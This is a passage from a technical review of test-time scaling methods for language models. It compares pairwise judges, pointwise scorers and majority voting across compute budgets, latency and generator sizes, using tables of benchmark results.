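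A single pointwise check per solution would use only 3 units, and a well-trained scorer may need no more than that. The comparison of trained judges showed that training can remove most of the accuracy advantage of judging in pairs.

### A cheaper rival

Some scorers output only a number, with no written reasoning. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B scorer of this kind in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Scoring 32 solutions from a 32B generator took 2% as much computation as writing them. Heimdall, a 32B judge that writes out its checks, took about 1.5 times as much computation as writing the solutions, even when it checked each solution only once.

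The small scorer was often worse than voting on its own, but it improved the vote when the researchers combined the two. One combination was weighted voting. Another, called pessimistic verification, gives each answer the value

average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of candidates with that answer. With N = 32, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for one that appears ten times. A rare answer can therefore win only with a much better score. The table gives accuracy with 32 candidates.

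| Benchmark | Voting | Highest score | Weighted voting | Pessimistic verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.4 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| LiveBench Math | 67.0 | 64.1 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPQA | 63.5 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

Weighting the vote with a scorer that adds 2% more computation gains 0.5 to 2.5 points, which makes it a harder baseline for a pairwise judge than plain voting. A judge that writes long checks should have to beat both, but the studies of pairwise judges above don't compare one with a weighted vote at equal compute.

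Montgomery and colleagues report that their method was up to 15.3% more accurate than Heimdall on AIME 2025 under the same time limit. That lead came at 13.8 minutes, which by their timings is just enough for the generator to write one solution and for Heimdall to check it twice. With one candidate, Heimdall had nothing to choose between, so the 15.3% mostly measures the value of having more candidates. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could choose among four, the lead was 2.8%.

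Heimdall did better at larger compute budgets. With two checks per solution, it overtook the low-compute scorer at a budget of about 35 unchecked solutions, or enough for eight or nine checked ones. Written checks can therefore be worthwhile at moderate budgets when the judge is good and its scores are combined with the vote.

### How should a larger budget be divided?

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a compute budget C between generating solutions and checking them as C grows. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split would have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

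Zhou and colleagues found almost the same pattern for pairwise judging. For each of ten hard programming problems, they generated 40 programs and had the judge compare all 780 pairs. This let them simulate any smaller tournament by reusing the stored verdicts. With a budget of B calls, the best number of candidates grew roughly as B^0.6. At 120 calls, the best choice was 20 candidates and 100 comparisons, or ten matches per candidate.

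They conclude that extra budget is better spent on sampling more candidates than on comparing each one more. Most of the extra calls would still go to comparisons, though, because every new candidate needs its own matches. If the pattern holds, doubling the budget to 240 calls would mean about 30 candidates and 210 comparisons, so only about ten of the 120 extra calls would go to writing new programs. In Singhi and colleagues' result, the total number of checks also grows almost in proportion to the budget.

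However, the ten problems favour comparison because Zhou and colleagues chose ones on which between one and four of 20 initial programs worked. Most pools therefore contained a working program, but a random pick would usually fail. Majority voting wasn't an option for these programs. More samples would matter more on a question that the generator almost never solves.

### Saving comparisons

The simplest way to reduce comparisons is to stop once the result can't change, as PairJudge RM's tournament does. If all the candidates give the same answer, the tournament needs no matches. Suppose seven of eight candidates end in "42", one ends in "126", and the judge always eliminates exactly one candidate per match. If the judge picks "42" over "126" 80% of the time, the tournament takes 1.25 matches on average, compared with seven in a plain knockout. Most of the judge's comparisons therefore go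 to questions on which the candidates disagree.

A league needs fewer matches if each candidate faces only a sample of the others. In Chen and colleagues' test with 16 candidates, four or five opponents per candidate were enough. With five opponents per candidate, and each result counted for both sides, the league takes 40 matches instead of the 120 in a full round robin. A knockout takes only 15, so a league makes sense mainly when protection from a single bad verdict is worth the extra judge calls.

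Another option is to choose matches as the tournament proceeds, as Singh and colleagues do in *V1*. Their selection method, V1-Infer, first makes sure that every candidate has met a minimum number of opponents. It then repeatedly sorts the candidates by current score and compares neighbours that haven't met yet. Neighbours have similar scores, so a match between them is more informative than one whose result is easy to predict.

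In each match, the judge rates both candidates from 1 to 10. If the ratings are r_i and r_j, the match has weight

w = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ),

where τ is a small minimum. A candidate's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half. Suppose it wins one match by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 5. The weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 0.86, whereas an ordinary win rate would be 0.5. This works well if the judge's rating gaps reflect its reliability, but a confident mistake does more damage.

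With 16 candidates, Singh and colleagues used 16, 32 or 48 of the 120 possible comparisons. On 131 programming problems with GPT-OSS-20B, pairing neighbours in the ranking gave 76.3% accuracy with 48 comparisons, and pairing candidates at random gave 72.5%. The difference is five problems, so the benefit of pairing neighbours is plausible but not firmly established. The method may also waste some comparisons, because comparing neighbours near the bottom of the ranking rarely affects which candidate finishes first.

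There is stronger evidence that comparisons beat a larger pool of answers. With a budget of 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks with pairwise judging and 33% with pointwise judging. The pointwise method could sample 32 programs and score each one, while the pairwise method sampled 16 and made 48 comparisons. Pairwise judging did better with half as many candidates because the judge chose among them more accurately. Singh and colleagues did not compare their method with majority voting on their mathematics benchmarks, so their results don't show whether comparisons would also beat extra votes there.

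Another way to limit the number of matches is to compare each new solution only with the current best, median and worst, as *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does. Each solution then needs at most three comparisons, so 64 solutions need fewer than 192, compared with 2,016 in a round robin. The paper uses this method to reward solutions during training, where it performed about as well as comparing every pair. For choosing one answer, the match against the current best would matter most.

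### Waiting for the answer

Sampling more solutions adds little waiting time if enough machines are available, because they can all generate solutions at once. Even a single chip can write a few solutions at once with little delay. On one H100, Montgomery and colleagues' generator took 273 seconds to write one solution, 288 seconds to write four, and 1,434 seconds to write 32. Checking those 32 solutions twice with Heimdall took another 3,424 seconds, while the small scorer took 1.7 seconds.

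A knockout adds a delay that more machines can't remove. If T_gen is the time to write a solution and T_comp the time for a comparison, Chen and colleagues give the minimum wait as

T_gen + log₂(N) × T_comp.

The method in *Reasoning Arena* saves time by starting comparisons as soon as the first solutions arrive.

Zhou and colleagues' full system, which alternates between comparing and rewriting programs, needs eight rounds and takes about 27 minutes with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They suggest starting more calls than necessary and discarding the slowest. Discarding these might not reduce accuracy, because the programs that arrived sooner were more often correct on their benchmarks.

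Liu and colleagues concede that PairJudge RM may be unsuitable for applications that need a quick answer. They propose spreading the comparisons over several chips, since they are independent. But the comparisons are independent only within a round, because the next round can't start until the judge has decided which answers advance.

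## Do smaller generators gain more than larger ones?

In the PairJudge RM study by Liu and colleagues, the judge's gain over majority voting was larger with candidates from Llama-3.1-8B than with those from Llama-3.1-70B, on both benchmarks and at every N. Size can't fully explain the gains, though, because the smallest generator, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest average gain on MATH-500. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

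| Benchmark | Generator | Single sample | Gain, N = 16 | Gain, N = 32 | Gain, N = 64 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0% | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-70B | 59.2% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| OlympiadBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| OlympiadBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 25.9% | −1.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
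| OlympiadBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 1.9 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

On MATH-500, the judge's average gain falls as the generator's single-sample accuracy rises. Qwen2.5-7B, though small, solves 73.6% of the problems with one sample, the same share as the 70B Llama model with a 64-sample vote. OlympiadBench fits this pattern less well, since the judge's average gain was almost zero with the 70B model and slightly larger with Qwen, the strongest of the three generators.

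The differences are also uncertain. At N = 64 on MATH-500, the gains with the two Llama models are 34 and 19 questions out of 500. If each gain has a standard error of about 1.5 points, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points. The 8B model gains more in all six comparisons, which makes luck less likely, but the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same questions.

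### Can a small generator with a judge replace a large one?

With 64 candidates and the judge, the 8B model scored 65.6% on MATH-500, more than the 59.2% that the 70B model scored with one sample. Most of the 8B model's gain came from voting, which raised its score from 42.0% to 58.8% without the judge. When the 70B model also drew 64 samples, a plain vote gave it 73.6%, 8 points above the 8B model with the judge. On OlympiadBench, the 8B model with the judge scored 25.5%, just below the 70B model's 25.9% with one sample.

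The smaller model doesn't save compute here either. If compute per token is proportional to model size and each of the judge's checks is as long as a solution, 64 solutions from the 8B model take as much compute as about 7 from the 70B model. The 7B judge's 63 checks add the equivalent of about 6 more. With the same compute, the 70B model could vote over 13 samples. It scored 70.2% with a vote over 16, so a vote over 13 would probably still beat the 65.6% that the 8B model reached with the judge.

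PairJudge RM was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solves 73.6% of MATH-500 by itself. Asking that original model once gives a better result than using PairJudge RM to choose among 64 candidates from the 8B Llama model, and it takes less computation. With candidates from the 70B model, the tournament reaches 77.4%, which beats a single Qwen answer, but a vote among 64 of Qwen's own answers reaches 78.0%.

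*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) defines the *Selection Increment* as a judge's accuracy when it chooses among candidates, minus the same model's accuracy when it answers without seeing the candidates. The experiments use multiple-choice questions about long videos. In the main experiments, Qwen3.5-27B writes eight candidates, and a prompted judge looks at frames from the video and picks from the whole list. On the TempCompass benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 beat the majority vote by 7.9 points as a judge, but it scored about one point higher when it answered the questions itself than it did as a judge.

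A judge can gain a lot from seeing the candidate answers and still score below a vote among them. On Video-Holmes, a harder benchmark, the small model Phi-3.5-Vision answered 32.5% of questions correctly alone and 51.8% when it could see the candidates, but the vote scored 58.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 7.9 points from the candidates but reached 62.0%, ahead of the vote. That lead includes questions on which the judge gave a right answer that no candidate had given. When only answers chosen from the candidates count, the lead is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

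Liu and colleagues don't report PairJudge RM's own problem-solving accuracy, but the accuracy of its starting model can stand in for it. At N = 64 on MATH-500, the increment over that accuracy is −8.0 points with the 8B Llama model's candidates, +3.8 with the 70B model's and +6.8 with Qwen's. The increment therefore rises with the strength of the generator, whereas the gain over majority voting falls.

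### Room for improvement

The judge's gain on MATH-500 differed between generators mostly because the majority vote made more errors with some than with others. The vote was wrong on about 42% of questions with the 8B Llama model, 28% with the 70B model and 22% with Qwen. Over all three values of N, the judge's net gain was 13%, 10% and 11% of those errors, respectively, so it was about equally good at correcting each generator's vote.

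This explanation doesn't fully account for the results on OlympiadBench. Majority voting was wrong on 60% to 80% of questions there, but the judge corrected a net 3% of the errors for the 8B model, 1.5% for Qwen and almost none for the 70B model. Many hard questions have few or no correct candidates, while a knockout gains most from extra candidates when p is near one half. The published PairJudge RM results don't include coverage, so it is unclear how many of the errors any judge could have corrected.

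Even coverage doesn't predict the gain reliably. On TempCompass, coverage was about 11 points above majority voting, and GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, gained 9.4 points over the vote. On another video benchmark, MLVU-Test, coverage was about 14 points above the vote, but the same judge scored 2 points below the vote, a difference that could be chance. In *Selecting or Solving?*, the accuracy of the vote predicted the gain better. No judge improved on a vote that was already right more than about 87% of the time, though only two sets of candidates were in that range.

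The difficulty analysis by Liu and colleagues seems at first to show where each generator's gain comes from. The table gives their MATH-500 results for each of the two Llama models, as the percentage of problems each selector got right.

| Generator | Selector | Easiest quarter | Second | Third | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 100 | 78 | 43 | 3 |
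| Llama-3.1-8B | Outcome reward model | 98 | 80 | 30 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PairJudge RM | 99 | 91 | 62 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Process reward model | 100 | 93 | 62 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Outcome reward model | 100 | 94 | 62 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | PairJudge RM | 100 | 98 | 89 | 22 |

The paper's claim of a 40% to 60% relative improvement on the harder half of the problems comes from comparing PairJudge RM with scoring models, not with majority voting. This choice of baseline affects the comparison between generator sizes. Over all problems, PairJudge RM beat the better of the two scoring models by 9.4 points with the 8B generator and by 9.8 points with the 70B one, so the larger generator gained just as much by this measure.

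The two Llama models' gains differ only when voting is the baseline, because voting works better for the 70B model. Voting beat the better scoring model by 6.0 points with the 70B model and by 2.6 points with the 8B model. The 8B model therefore gains more over voting partly because its majority answer is less reliable.

### Are a weaker generator's mistakes easier to catch?

The judge may also be more accurate when the generator is weak. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models both to write solutions and to judge each other's solutions one at a time, without special training. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison includes only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so problem difficulty doesn't explain the drop.

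The kind of mistake changes as generators improve. Weak models more often contradict themselves or make errors visible on the surface. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model look for surface errors, and it found fewer in the solutions of stronger generators.

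A change of this size would have a large effect on a tournament. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from either generator, rejects wrong ones at the two rates above, and a coin toss settles ties. Judge accuracy c would then be about 0.82 with the weaker generator and 0.56 with the stronger. On a question that both generators solve 30% of the time, a plain knockout among eight answers would select a correct one about 74% of the time with the weaker generator and 38% with the stronger.

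Zhou and colleagues also measured how filtering solutions with a judge changes the gap between a small generator and a large one. GPT-4o judged 64 solutions per problem, and the score was the share of correct solutions among those it accepted. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma-2-9B trailed Gemma-2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and 2.5 points after. This is one of the more favourable cases; over whole sets of problems, the gap between most pairs of weak and strong models shrank by 30% to 50%.

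The gain peaked with weak-to-medium generators rather than the very weakest, because judges were somewhat less likely to recognize the weakest models' correct solutions. With strong generators, replacing a 7B judge with GPT-4o made little difference, since both missed most of the mistakes. The study measured all these gains against a single sample, and a vote might have narrowed the gaps too. It therefore supports the idea that weak generators' errors are easier to detect, but doesn't show that weak generators gain more over majority voting.

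The gain may also depend on how closely the judge and generator are related. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and considered a generator that keeps sampling until a pointwise judge accepts a solution. They define the judge's gain as its precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) minus single-sample accuracy. On average, the gain was largest when the judge and generator came from different families and smallest when a model judged its own solutions. It was also smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

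This could lower PairJudge RM's gain with Qwen2.5-7B, because the judge was fine-tuned from that model. But Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models were the worst at judging their own solutions, and they suspect that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in 1% to 2% of those from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The penalty may therefore be smaller for a Qwen2.5 judge, and fine-tuning may have reduced it further.

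The video study has a cleaner example in Video-Holmes, where majority votes among Qwen's candidates and among Muse's own were both right about 59% of the time. As a judge, Muse beat the vote by 2.8 points with Qwen's candidates and by 0.8 points with its own. On TempCompass, Muse beat the vote by 7.9 points with Qwen's candidates but did 0.4 points worse than the vote with its own. However, the vote among its own candidates was also much more accurate, at 87.5% against 79.2%. Having less room for improvement and Muse judging its own answers could each have contributed to that drop.

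The PairJudge RM results cover only three generators, too few to separate these causes. The 8B Llama model has the least accurate vote, is weaker than the model the judge is built on, comes from a different family than that model, and wrote every candidate in the judge's training data. All four differences should increase its gain. Testing a judge trained on Qwen's candidates, or one built on a Llama model, would help separate them.

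### One selector and three sizes of generator

Toshniwal and colleagues tested the effect of generator size with better controls. They used their 1.7B selector to choose from lists of eight candidates, with each list produced by one of three Qwen3 generators. The table shows the results for the selector version trained on mathematics, averaged over eight selection runs.

| Benchmark | Generator | Single sample | Voting | Selector | Coverage | Gain over majority |
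|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1.7B | 45.4 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 1.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 4B | 72.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 8B | 76.3 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7B | 37.9 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 4B | 61.7 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 8B | 69.2 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.7 | 1.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 1.7B | 25.0 | 25.0 | 36.3 | 53.3 | 11.3 |
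| HMMT 2025 | 4B | 41.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 5.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 8B | 40.4 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 6.3 |

The smallest generator (1.7B) improved the most only on HMMT, with a gain of 11.3 points. On the two AIME sets, no generator gained more than 2 points, and the 1.7B and 8B generators gained nearly the same amount. The 4B generator gained least on all three benchmarks, so the gains did not decline steadily with size. Each benchmark has 30 problems, so the 11.3-point gain equals between three and four problems, and each AIME gain equals less than one.

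Majority voting explains the unusual HMMT result. With the 1.7B generator, voting was no better than a single sample, although more than half the problems had a correct candidate. The selector therefore had 28 points to gain over voting, and it recovered 40% of them. With the 8B generator, it had less than 7 points to gain and recovered 94% of them. The selector thus recovered the largest share of the available gain with the largest generator.

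The selector had trained only on candidates from the 1.7B model, which might have favoured that generator. But a prompted 8B selector without this training showed the same pattern on HMMT, with gains of 13.8, 3.8 and 5.8 points for the three generators from smallest to largest. The large gain with the smallest generator can therefore occur without familiarity from training.

### When the stronger generator gains more

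Weaker generators do not always gain more from a tournament. Guan and Du ran theirs on candidates from five models, using GPT-5-mini to judge the candidates from three of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other two. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of majority voting, then that of the tournament, with eight candidates.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, judged by GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, judged by itself | GPT-5.2, judged by GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged by itself | Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by 2.5 Flash |
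|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 21.3 → 31.3 | 53.3 → 64.7 | 66.0 → 82.7 | 88.0 → 90.0 | 96.7 → 98.0 |
| HMMT | 7.5 → 10.8 | 25.8 → 35.5 | 26.9 → 39.8 | 37.6 → 38.7 | 50.5 → 54.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.3 → 14.3 | 10.0 → 11.3 | 12.0 → 15.0 | 8.0 → 13.3 | 48.0 → 49.7 |
| Chess, legal moves | 10.7 → 15.7 | 43.7 → 53.3 | 52.7 → 70.0 | 62.7 → 73.0 | 99.0 → 98.7 |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, stronger generators gained more on AIME: 10.0 points for Qwen3-8B, 11.3 for GPT-5-mini and 16.7 for GPT-5.2. The gains followed the same order on HMMT and the chess task. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2 each gained 3.0 points. Of the two Gemini models, the smaller gained more on three tasks and the larger gained more on HMMT.

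GPT-5.2 seems to be in the middle range, where a judge has the most room to improve on majority voting. On AIME, 87% of problems had a correct answer among 16 candidates, but a majority vote over eight was right on only 66%. Qwen3-8B's candidates probably included a correct answer much less often. Majority voting with Gemini 3.1 Pro left a judge hardly anything to correct on AIME and chess.

Judge accuracy doesn't explain the difference in gain between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges preferred the correct AIME solution in 85.6% of mixed matches with GPT-5.2's candidates and in 89.5% with Gemini's, yet the gain was more than ten times as large with GPT-5.2. However, these two generators had different judges. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B had the same judge, which makes them easier to compare, but Guan and Du didn't calculate confidence intervals for Qwen3-8B, whose gain on HMMT was three problems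 out of 93.

GPT-5-mini was usually more accurate when it answered the questions itself than when it judged Qwen3-8B's answers. On AIME, judging Qwen3-8B's answers gave 31.3% accuracy, while a vote among GPT-5-mini's own answers gave 53.3%. Answering for itself was also much better on HMMT and chess. Judging Qwen3-8B's answers was better only on Humanity's Last Exam, where it gave 14.3%, compared with 10.0% for a vote among GPT-5-mini's own answers and 11.3% for a tournament among them.

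### Does a judge trained on weaker generators still serve stronger ones?

A trained judge may stay in use while generators improve, as was already the case for PairJudge RM when Liu and colleagues tested it on the 70B Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem directly in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They divided generators into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style problems with one sample, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Llama-3.1-8B was in the weak group and Qwen2.5-7B was in the strong one.

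They then trained pairwise judges on solutions from one group and tested them on both. The weak and strong sets used the same questions. Each pair contained a correct and a wrong solution by the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model's style. GPT-4o wrote the example verdicts. The judges learned to copy the correct ones, to prefer correct verdicts over wrong ones (direct preference optimization, or DPO), or both.

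The table shows the combined method's results on questions the judges hadn't seen in training. A verdict counts only if the judge is right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Candidates from | No judge training | Trained on weak generators | Trained on strong generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | weak generators | 30.8 | 58.5 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | strong generators | 27.8 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
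| Ministral-8B | weak generators | 33.8 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-8B | strong generators | 29.1 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | weak generators | 40.8 | 71.4 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-24B | strong generators | 38.0 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Judges trained on weak generators' solutions keep most of the benefit of training when they judge strong generators' solutions. They scored 24 to 28 points higher on these than the same models without judge training. Training on strong generators' solutions instead added another 4 to 8 points, and it lowered accuracy on weak generators' solutions by only about one point on average across all three judges and all three training methods.

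Singh and colleagues stress that every judge trained on weak generators did worse on strong ones. The average drop was 3.6 points, but untrained models dropped by 3.5 points on the same pairs. Strong generators' mistakes therefore appear to be harder to judge with or without training, as Zhou and colleagues also found. Training on weak generators didn't make the drop noticeably worse, but it didn't remove it either, which training on strong generators can do.

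A few points of judge accuracy matter more in a tournament than in a single match. For a question with p = 0.3, lowering c from 0.70 to 0.67 reduces a plain knockout's accuracy at N = 64 from 84% to 77%. The scores in the table can't be used directly in that formula, because they count a judgment as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, but small losses would add up over the rounds in the same way.

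The size of the problem also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, the drop with the combined method was only about one point for each of the two judges tested, and training on strong generators helped by 3.2 and 4.4 points.

Updating an old judge was less effective than training a new one. Singh and colleagues took DPO judges trained on weak generators and trained them further on strong ones. In the version they highlight, accuracy on strong generators' solutions to new questions rose by 3.3 points for the Llama judge and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and didn't rise for Ministral-8B. Training from scratch on strong generators raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points, respectively. They describe the updated judges more favourably because the gap in accuracy between weak and strong generators' solutions narrowed, but for the two Mistral-family judges it narrowed mostly because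 accuracy on the weak generators' solutions fell.

The 1.7B selector of Toshniwal and colleagues transferred well to larger generators in mathematics. Averaged over the three benchmarks, training raised its accuracy by 14 points on candidates from the 1.7B generator, 9 points on those from the 4B generator and 8 points on those from the 8B generator. The trained selector was 1.5 points behind the prompted 8B selector on the 1.7B generator's candidates and level with it on those of both larger generators. It did not fall further behind as the candidates improved, which suggests that the smaller gains do not mean the training was less useful with larger generators.

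In programming, much less of the gain carried over to larger generators. A version of the selector trained on code improved by 2.1 points when choosing among programs from the 1.7B generator, but by only 0.7 and 1.0 points with programs from the 4B and 8B generators, respectively.
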